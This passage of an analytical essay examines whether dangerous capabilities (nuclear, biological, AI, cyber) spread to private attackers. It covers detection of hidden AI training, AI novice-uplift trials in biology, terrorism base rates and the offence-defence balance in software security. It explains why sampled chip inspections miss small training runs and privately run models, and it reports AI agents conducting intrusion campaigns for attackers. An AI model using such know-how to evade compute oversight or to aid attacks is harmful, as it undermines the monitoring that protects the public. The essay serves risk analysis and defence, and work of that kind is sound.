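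These governments kept large projects hidden for years, despite satellites and foreign spies, because they controlled the police and the press and could terrify anyone tempted to talk. A private group has no such powers, and has to hide from its own government as well as from foreign ones. But the discoveries also suggest that large projects are eventually found. A small experiment in South Korea left much less to see. In 2004, after agreeing to wider inspections, the government disclosed that a few of its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. Apparently nobody outside had noticed, though the experiment was nowhere near producing a bomb.

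These cases are a biased sample because they include only projects that somebody discovered. Their average time to discovery is weak evidence of how many others remain hidden.

Illicit drug production gives a better idea of what happens when many private groups use a publicly known method. American police recorded nearly 24,000 finds of methamphetamine laboratories, dump sites and equipment in 2004. After Congress restricted sales of a cold medicine used to make the drug, the number of laboratories fell, and the Drug Enforcement Administration counted 890 in 2019. By then large producers in Mexico had taken over the market, and the drug had become purer and cheaper. Colombia destroys thousands of cocaine laboratories a year, yet the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that the country's potential cocaine output rose by 53% in 2023, to a record.

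Drug makers are easier to find than weapon makers in one respect, because they need customers and have to keep producing. They are also far more numerous, because drugs are profitable. More importantly, police can succeed against drugs without finding every site. If they find each of 20 sites with a probability of 95%, they will miss only one on average, which would be an extraordinary result against drugs. But the chance that they find all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36%. With a technology like Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", a single undetected group could cause a catastrophe.

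### What a hidden AI project would show

Training a leading model takes machinery on a scale that outsiders can see. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 10,000 to 100,000 chips in Barnett's estimate would draw between 15 and 150 megawatts. The higher figure is about the average use of 125,000 American homes. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed Elon Musk's AI data centre in Memphis from the air with a heat-sensitive camera. It counted 33 gas turbines giving off heat, though the company had applied for a permit for only 15. The company had announced the data centre publicly, so the photographs don't show that outsiders could find a hidden one, but they do show that outsiders with an aircraft can count the turbines running at a known site.

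Heat and electricity use show that chips are running, but not what they are computing. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much the same from above as one that answers customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell them apart, in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show how any model the inspectors found had been trained.

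Inspecting a random sample of chips is a good way to detect large runs but not small ones. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 30 chips at random, the chance that at least one was used for it is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If the company instead used eight chips to run a finished model, the same inspection would find one of them only about 0.2% of the time. The method also assumes that inspectors know where the chips are, and nobody has a register of chip locations for the whole world.

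Running a copied model privately gives outsiders almost nothing to notice. A server with eight chips draws about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, needs no unusual staff and produces no waste except heat. Use of a model is more visible when it runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can read the requests. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had caught a group using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had closed the accounts. It judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no company could have noticed that use, though the victims might still have detected the attack from traces on their computers.

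Training an AI model may become harder to detect. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The newest models would still need enormous data centres, but a small company could train a model equal to today's without attracting attention. Premise 3 therefore already holds for running an AI model, but does not currently hold for training a leading one.

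### What secrecy costs the maker

People who work in secret can't openly ask suppliers for help, consult specialists or test what they have made. Zhu hired people who had no laboratory experience and would not ask questions, among them former supermarket workers and mobile phone salespeople. His attempt to manufacture tests failed, some of the freezers broke down or were failing for lack of power, and the samples in Las Vegas decayed. He may have been a careless manager who would have failed in the open too, but staff who never ask questions are unlikely to point out mistakes. Iraq's secret program had money, scientists and a state behind it, but after nearly a decade it still had not enriched enough uranium for a bomb.

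Hiding a project can slow it down, and a longer project is more likely to be discovered. If hiding doubles the time that three people need from 24 months to 48, their chance of staying undetected falls from 87% to 75% by the first formula. Strangers also have more time to notice them.

This objection is most persuasive when a copier still has to develop something, such as an engineered organism, which Montague thinks needs long testing. It is much less persuasive when the copy is already finished. Whoever used the stolen hacking tools did not need to consult the engineers who wrote them or repeat their tests, because the tools already worked. Similarly, the developer of a downloaded AI model has already tested it.

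AI could also make it easier to keep work on other technologies secret. Someone who puts a technical question to a model running on a private computer, rather than to a colleague, avoids creating another insider. Such advice lowers *k* in the exposure formula, and good advice also lowers *T*. It doesn't provide materials or practical skill, so a biological project would still have to buy supplies, handle them and dispose of the waste.

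## Whether those with access have the skill and the wish to use it

Someone who has secretly obtained a dangerous technology still has to be able to use it and want to. Premise 4 is that some people meet both conditions. Private attackers have very rarely tried to kill thousands of people with such technologies, but we can't tell from that alone what cheaper access would do. If attacks are rare because the work is difficult, making it easier should lead to more of them, but it may make little difference if they are rare because hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale.

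### Why written instructions are not enough

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing something and by working beside others who can already do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell." Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, distinguish three kinds. Some tacit knowledge is unwritten only because nobody had the time or the wish to write it down. Some is physical, like riding a bicycle, and each person has to learn it by practice. The rest is spread across teams of people with different specialities, none of whom has all of it. A better manual could supply the first kind, but it can't replace practice or a team.

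Laboratory biology depends heavily on skill learned through practice. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares learning it to an apprenticeship in plumbing or surgery. A student can need more than 50 attempts just to move small amounts of liquid accurately.

Two scholars of biological weapons, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, reached a similar view by studying the American and Soviet weapons programmes. Ouagrham-Gormley collected oral histories from people who had worked in them. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she said that analysts mistakenly think about biology as they do about nuclear weapons, where materials and technology are the main obstacle. Because biological equipment has peaceful uses and can be bought, these analysts conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make.

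*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ouagrham-Gormley, describes a case in which detailed instructions and samples were not enough to make a weapon. A Soviet institute designed a bacterial weapon and sent both to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff couldn't make the weapon until some of the designers came to work alongside them. Even then, adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and it took five years in all to achieve production.

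If trained staff with a government behind them needed so much help, a few amateurs with a downloaded recipe look unlikely to succeed. But the Soviet plant was making a weapon for an army, and terrorists could settle for much less. Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses that turning an organism into a weapon requires producing enough of it, keeping it stable and finding a way to spread it, and that each stage needs different skills. This objection is weaker for contagious diseases, which spread by themselves.

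In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. They warn that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

Specialists disagree widely about how many people already have the skills. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports two estimates of the number of Americans with the expertise and facilities to misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND put it at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, while Montague, who doubts that weak actors could engineer a global catastrophe, put it at 40 to 70. They disagree mainly about how difficult one late step is and whether colleagues would notice a long unauthorised project.

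### The Nth Country Experiment

In the Nth Country Experiment, young physicists at Livermore designed a nuclear weapon from published sources. The laboratory wanted to know how easily one more country, the "nth", could work out how to build a bomb. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in 1964, and Robert Selden later took Pipkorn's place. To test an idea, they described the test on paper, and experienced weapon designers calculated what would have happened and sent back the result.

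The experiment is strong evidence that keeping a design secret will not stop capable people from working it out again, but much weaker evidence that they could build the weapon. Because the tests were imaginary, the physicists did none of the practical work in which tacit knowledge matters most, such as making parts or finding out why a real test had failed. They also had doctorates in physics and knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

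### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had advantages that few private groups have had. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and some estimates put its wealth as high as a billion dollars. Its members included science graduates from good universities. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse, and that it turned to violence after he failed to win a seat in parliament. Aum sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes.

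Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme began in 1990 under a former graduate student in biology. Over the next few years, the cult repeatedly released what it believed were deadly agents in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. Neighbours complained of a foul smell after one release in 1993, but officials didn't identify the cause. When scientists tested a stored sample years later, they found a harmless strain of anthrax.

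The cult's chemists had more success. In June 1994 the cult used a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a lawsuit against it, and killed seven people. It built a factory to make the agent by the tonne, but the factory never worked as planned. Expecting a police raid, the cult hurriedly made a batch, which five members released on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Thirteen people died, a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020, and thousands needed treatment. Police raided the cult's buildings two days after the attack.

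Danzig, the former Navy Secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a study published in 2011. They judged that the cult's biological programme had failed but that its chemical programme was more capable than its attacks suggested. The cult's leaders funded its scientists well but interfered with their work and overestimated the results. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that Aum never worked out how or where to release its nerve agent. With better planning, it could have killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands.

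Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence that money, staff and years of effort don't guarantee success in making biological weapons. But it is a single case from more than thirty years ago, and the group might have succeeded with a different chief biologist. Its members' motives are also worrying, because a large organisation with many educated people pursued mass murder for years without enough of them refusing or informing on it to stop it.

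### What AI does for a beginner

An AI model can explain a procedure, answer questions at any hour and suggest why an experiment failed. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures the last of these abilities with 322 questions about laboratory problems. About three dozen expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. The score is low partly because each question lists several statements, and a person must pick out every true one and no false ones. With five statements there are 32 possible answers. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't ask colleagues or use AI.

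Novices with AI scored 28% in an experiment reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55% to 61% without human help, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A person working with a model can therefore do much worse than a model alone, perhaps because the person rejects good answers or asks poor questions.

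Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the virology test. Ten had no scientific background, and 47 had studied science or engineering and could program but were new to biology. Some used AI models from the first half of 2025 and others had only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

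The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect on written plans. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recreating a virus as people who used only the internet. Odds are not the same as probability, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have, rather than 47%.

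#### The Active Site trial

The non-profit Active Site tested whether such gains carry over to a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet. The judges did not know who had used AI.

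*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of people who completed the three core tasks with the share that the planners and a panel of forecasters had expected.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

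AI users got further through most of the steps, and more of them succeeded at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. On the one task with enough successes to check, people who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

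So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. At the top of their confidence interval, AI would have raised the completion rate by almost 11 percentage points, from 6.6% to about 17%. That is slightly more than Righetti assumed when he estimated how much AI could raise the risk of an epidemic. The trial makes an effect this large look unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

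The trial was easier than a real attempt in that the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in that participants had at most 156 hours and only four hours of training in using AI. Righetti, a senior author of the study, told the Hindustan Times that people shouldn't dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded. He also wrote in a post for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

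#### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Ouagrham-Gormley explained the result to the Hindustan Times by saying that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Joe Torres, her co-author on the trial, said the models often gave plausible but wrong answers.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) used the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI to find out where they had gone wrong. One task began with choices that required only a computer. Of the 60 AI users who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle, but many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. The success rate among people with a workable plan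 was 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

The true success rate for practical work may be lower than 41%, because people who planned well were probably more capable than the rest. Still, more of the failures came from bad advice, and fewer from poor manual skill, than the first analysis suggested. This matters because developers can improve the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes.

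#### Newer models and other tests

Active Site planned a second trial for late 2026, and no results had appeared by early December. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, was too small to support many conclusions. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI has reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. AISI has published few details of that work, so it is hard to tell why its findings are so much more alarming than Active Site's.

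Tests of newer models have mostly involved writing plans. Anthropic found that people with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked faster and wrote better plans for difficult virology experiments than people who had only the internet. Every plan still contained a critical error that would have made the real experiment fail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI may help far more with analysis on a computer than with physical work.

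Machines might take over some of the physical work too. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents plan and run experiments that a person requests in ordinary language. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and helped when equipment failed, but that the person requesting the experiment needs much less skill. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, so they don't show that a novice could use such a laboratory to do dangerous work.

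Danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to skill. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would about double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

### Why so few people have tried

The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile from public reports, lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. A 2022 study by Derrick Tin and colleagues found only 33 attacks with biological agents in the database between 1970 and 2019. Those attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injuries came from one incident in 1984, when members of a religious commune in Oregon poisoned local people to try to swing a county election.

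Olvera counts only one fatal biological attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI eventually blamed a government scientist. Such counts vary with the definition of an attack, and they miss plots that police kept quiet and failures that nobody noticed. The public learned of Aum's biological releases only after the arrests of 1995. But no plausible correction to the count would produce a long record of mass killing.

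There are three common explanations for why such attacks are rare: few people may want mass death, those who do may find other weapons more useful, or they may lack the means. To see why the difference matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that each explanation has to account for the same record of one attempt a year.

| Why attempts are rare | People who want mass death | Share who would choose this weapon | Share of those who are able to use it | Attempts now | Attempts if everyone were able |
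|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people want it | 2 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Other weapons serve better | 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Attackers lack the means | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

Cheaper access is a disaster only in the last row, but preferences can change. If the new weapon became easier and more reliable than a bomb, the share choosing it in the middle row could rise from 0.2% to 100%, and attempts would also reach 1,000. Years of cheap access without an attack would therefore not prove that further improvements were safe.

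#### Do few people want it?

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, and almost none of the recipients attack anyone. This is good evidence that skill doesn't make people murderous, but weaker evidence about how others would behave with the same skill, because people who finish a doctorate tend to be patient and have careers to lose.

Airline pilots offer another rough check, since a pilot can kill a planeload of people in minutes. Investigators have blamed about five airline crashes since the mid-1990s on a pilot's deliberate act, though some of those findings are disputed. If about 250,000 airline pilots were working in an average year, that is roughly 0.7 cases per million pilots a year, about twice the rate at which Righetti assumes biology PhDs would attempt an attack. However, fewer people would sustain their intention through months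 of laboratory work than through the few minutes a suicidal pilot needs.

Amodei fears that AI will give skill to malicious people of ordinary ability who could otherwise do little harm. How much this would add to the risk depends on how often skill and malice already occur together. Suppose that, among a billion adults, one in a million wants to cause a catastrophe and 1% have the skill. If skill and malice are unrelated, ten people have both. If skilled people are only a tenth as likely to be malicious, one person has both. Giving everyone the skill would raise the number to about 1,000, a hundredfold increase in the first case and a thousandfold increase in the second. Righetti instead assumes that biology PhDs are more likely than other people to try to cause harm, in which case people who newly gain the skill would add less to the risk.

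#### Do other weapons serve better?

Olvera says biosecurity practitioners regard biological agents as poor weapons. An attacker can't control when or where a disease spreads, and it may kill the attacker's own supporters. Bombs and guns are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. A month after Aum's attack on the subway, two men with few resources killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a homemade truck bomb.

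Attackers who have used AI seem to have similar preferences. University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used several AI models in combat operations and to design explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). AI may therefore make the older weapons more attractive too, and may not draw attackers towards biology at all.

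This is a persuasive account of terrorists with political aims, who need surviving supporters and want to choose their victims. It doesn't apply to somebody who wants as many people as possible to die, since a weapon that nobody can control would suit that person.

#### Do attackers lack the means?

Aum wanted biological weapons and couldn't make them work. Al-Qaeda also sought them but never carried out a biological attack. For groups like these, inability is the best explanation, and easier access would remove an obstacle. The three explanations are probably true of different people. Most biologists don't want to kill anyone, most terrorists are content with bombs, and a few fanatics have wanted something worse than they could build. Easier access matters most for the fanatics, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there are.

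### People who want to end humanity

In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman identified three sets of beliefs that attackers could use to justify destroying humanity, including their own followers. Some groups, including Aum, think that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Some extreme environmentalists think that other species can flourish only if humanity disappears. On a third, philosophical view, reducing suffering matters above all, so painlessly ending all life could count as a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted this last view.

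In May 2025 a lone attacker who thought it wrong to bring people into a world of suffering bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chatbot to research explosives. He held a belief that could justify killing everybody but still chose a bomb, so his case fits two of the explanations for rarity.

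Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity. They take some comfort that a project on this scale has so far needed a group. An individual can want the world to end for any private reason, but a group's members usually have to share one, and few ideologies call for killing everyone. Recruiting also risks exposing the plot. RISE, a small American group, planned to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members. In 1972 some of its recruits informed the authorities, and Chicago police arrested its two young leaders.

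Kelly allows that AI may be able to replace a lone attacker's helpers. If it could, we would have to count everyone with a private reason to end the world, not just the few groups whose members agree on one. Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded that terrorists were extremely unlikely to cause human extinction in the near to medium term, because their ambitions had always far exceeded their abilities. That conclusion assumes that attackers will remain incapable, so it isn't evidence that they will.

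### The Rees–Pinker bet

Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website that records public wagers, that a single event of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning no later than the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him, with $400 at stake. Pinker thought that people exaggerate such dangers because disasters are easy to imagine, and that very few people want to commit mass murder by disease.

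COVID-19 easily caused enough casualties before the deadline, but Rees wins only if the virus escaped through human error or someone released it on purpose, and that remains unresolved. In June 2025 a panel advising the World Health Organization said that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not provided.

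Whoever wins, no private attacker came close to causing a million casualties by 2020, which supports Pinker somewhat. But even if the risk of such an attack had been 4% a year, there would have been a 48% chance of no such attack in the 18 years from 2003 to 2020.

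## Whether wider access helps attackers more than defenders

Premise 5 is that defence doesn't improve as fast as attack. People with the skill and the wish to do harm may still fail, because a technology that helps attackers often helps defenders too. If a cheap AI model lets ten times as many thieves look for weaknesses in a bank's software, the bank can use the same model to find and repair those weaknesses first. Whether defenders can act in time depends on features that vary greatly between technologies.

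### What tips the balance

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) makes the common argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Zhang applies it to computer security, and adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them in the systems attackers are most likely to target. A bank can survive a few successful attacks by restoring its files and refunding its customers, but a single release of a contagious disease may cause a catastrophe. However, Sandberg and Nelson point out that an attack is a chain of steps, so a defender who misses the first step may still stop the attack at a later one.

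Much also depends on how fast a fix spreads. A software fix is a file, so it is as easy to copy as the attack it prevents, and it stops every attacker who relies on the flaw it repairs, however many there are. The number of capable attackers therefore matters less in software than for a weapon that defenders must intercept each time. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and WannaCry did its damage after Microsoft had released one.

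Defenses also need funding, which is hard to arrange when they are public goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop non-payers from using them. Repairs to free software are an example. Suppose that fixing a flaw costs $50,000 and saves each of 1,000 companies $500. The total benefit is ten times the cost, but no company gains by paying for the work alone, so an unpaid volunteer may do it or it may not get done. Watching for new diseases has the same problem, which is one reason governments fund it. Attackers seldom have this problem because the gains from an attack, such as stolen money, go to whoever carried it out.

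### How the balance can change direction

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between offence and defence can change as both sides spend more. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, that three-to-one ratio may not hold at higher spending. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless, because invaders will go round it. If both sides double their spending, the defender can finish the wall, and the invaders' extra soldiers may not make up for losing the way round.

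They apply the same idea to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has discovered and the defenders have not. Suppose that a program contains *N* flaws, that attackers find *A* of them and that defenders find and repair *D*. If the two sides search independently, the chance that defenders have also found any particular flaw is *D*/*N*. The expected number that only the attackers know about is therefore

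*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives the following results.

| Flaws that each side finds | Chance that defenders also found a given flaw | Flaws that only attackers know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives attackers more flaws to use. Once defenders have found more than half the flaws, attackers have trouble finding any others. If there are ten flaws and defenders find five, attackers need to find only two to expect one that still works, but if defenders find nine, attackers need to find all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they get a similar result from a model of a ground invasion.

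If they are right, premise 5 could be true of a technology for some years and then become false. AI that finds flaws cheaply moves both attackers and defenders down the table, but we can't tell which row applies now because nobody knows how many flaws remain. The computer security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders fix, which would make defenders' searches nearly pointless. His argument fits the top row but not the bottom one.

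The calculation rests on three simplifying assumptions. The first is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, although people using similar AI tools may well find the same flaws, which would help defenders. The second is that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers write new code every day. The third is that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they repaired only half, attackers would have 0.95 usable flaws when each side found one, 3.75 when each found five, and five when each found all ten. The number would never fall, so there would be no point at which further discoveries began to favour defenders.

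### What happened to software in 2026

In 2026 AI models became good enough to find serious software flaws in large numbers. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's count of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The French technology site Clubic wrote that month that this was more than twice the total for 2025, and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. A recorded flaw is one that somebody has found, and it may have been in the program for years. Some of the increase also comes from organisations adding old flaws to the records, according to *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026).

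If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays at 1.4%, the number exploited also doubles, from roughly 700 to 1,400. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%.

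Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* reports a more hopeful view from Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who judged that leading AI models were, for now, more likely to help defenders. In the first half of the year, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, a steady number despite the surge in discoveries. The share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%, but the median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. These counts don't measure damage, and one exploited flaw in a widely used program can do more harm than many in obscure ones.

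#### Finding flaws and fixing them

The best evidence on repairs comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. The company withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other defenders, so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. One partner, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws in one new version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself, and within weeks it described the difficulty of repairing flaws, compared with finding them, as a major challenge, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

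By 2 November the company had reported 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software and published details of 7,349 in a public register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* explains what happened to them.

| Entries in the register | Number |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Real, not yet reported to the program's maintainers | 193 |
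| Real, reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Real and marked as fixed | 217 |

After seven months, the register showed fixes for 217 of the 5,276 real flaws, or about 4%. At that rate, clearing the reported backlog would take about 13 years. Garrity found that the pace was slowing, with only 15 more fixes recorded since September (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)).

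The true picture is probably better than the register shows. It covers only open-source programs, so it omits repairs that Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*). When maintainers do act, they can be quick. In May, serious flaws that Mythos had found took about two weeks on average to patch, though some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports (The Indian Express, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*).

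Those maintainers are often the volunteers in the public-good example. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had checked 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor ones. AI had made the reports easier to produce, but he still had to read them. A large backlog is also a risk if details leak or if attackers with similar models find the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders have moved a long way down the table in finding flaws but much less far in repairing them.

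#### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws got out before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were repaired. TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

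In this case, defenders using AI found the flaws first, and the fix seems to have spread quickly enough. But five days is a short time to judge by, since the median flaw exploited in early 2026 went 80 days before anyone was known to have attacked it. Organisations also had to restrict their own websites to protect them. If an attacker had found the flaws first, they would have had no warning.

#### Intrusion by lone operators

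In November 2025, Anthropic caught a suspected state-sponsored group that had left most of its work to AI agents. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this practice had spread to every class of attacker it studied, including lone individuals. An activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each kept up campaigns against many victims. The company's investigators thought such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

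This is the clearest case so far of a method moving from states to individuals, and the move took less than a year. It supports premises 2 and 4 more directly than premise 5, because it shows who can attack but gives little evidence of how much defenders have improved. Anthropic can see only the people who use its own models, and it chose these cases because they were unusual. It stopped the operations, and the harm was theft, spying and extortion, which are serious but far below the scale that premise 1 requires.

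### Why biology is harder to defend

Dario Amodei wrote for Anthropic in July 2026 that he feared biology would strongly favour attackers. A capable enough model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take several years even in the best case. He gave the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines as an example of how long a fast response takes.

Better AI could speed up vaccine design, but design was already the fastest part of getting the COVID-19 vaccines to people. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and one company had designed its vaccine within days. Testing took most of the rest of the year. Making and distributing the doses took even longer, and only about half the world's people had completed a first course by the end of 2021.

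An epidemic can spread widely before a vaccine is ready. If 100 people have caught a disease and the total doubles every week, about 100,000 will have caught it after ten weeks and 100 million after twenty, unless something slows the spread. People can slow it by staying apart and wearing masks until there is a vaccine, but these measures are very disruptive.

Software developers can also search their own code for flaws and fix them, but nobody can rewrite the human body to remove its weaknesses. Vaccines and drugs only work around them, and health workers have to deliver these one person at a time to people who may refuse. Searching for the weaknesses in advance can be dangerous too, because an attacker could use a scientist's finding about which altered virus would be most harmful.

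Defenders in biology do have some advantages. They have laboratories, hospitals and thousands of trained staff, while a private attacker has to acquire scarce practical skills in secret. Some protection also works without anyone knowing which disease is coming. Clean indoor air and good masks reduce the spread of many airborne diseases at once, including natural ones, so they are worth having even if nobody ever attacks. This breadth matters because defenders would never get near the bottom of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table if they had to prepare a separate vaccine for every possible virus. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, also notes that better disease surveillance and response seem purely stabilising, whereas one country's missile defences can frighten another.

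Premise 5 is therefore more convincing for biology than for software, but only for attackers who can make a disease that spreads. AI had not clearly given novices that ability by late 2026. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

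### Using the time before a capability spreads

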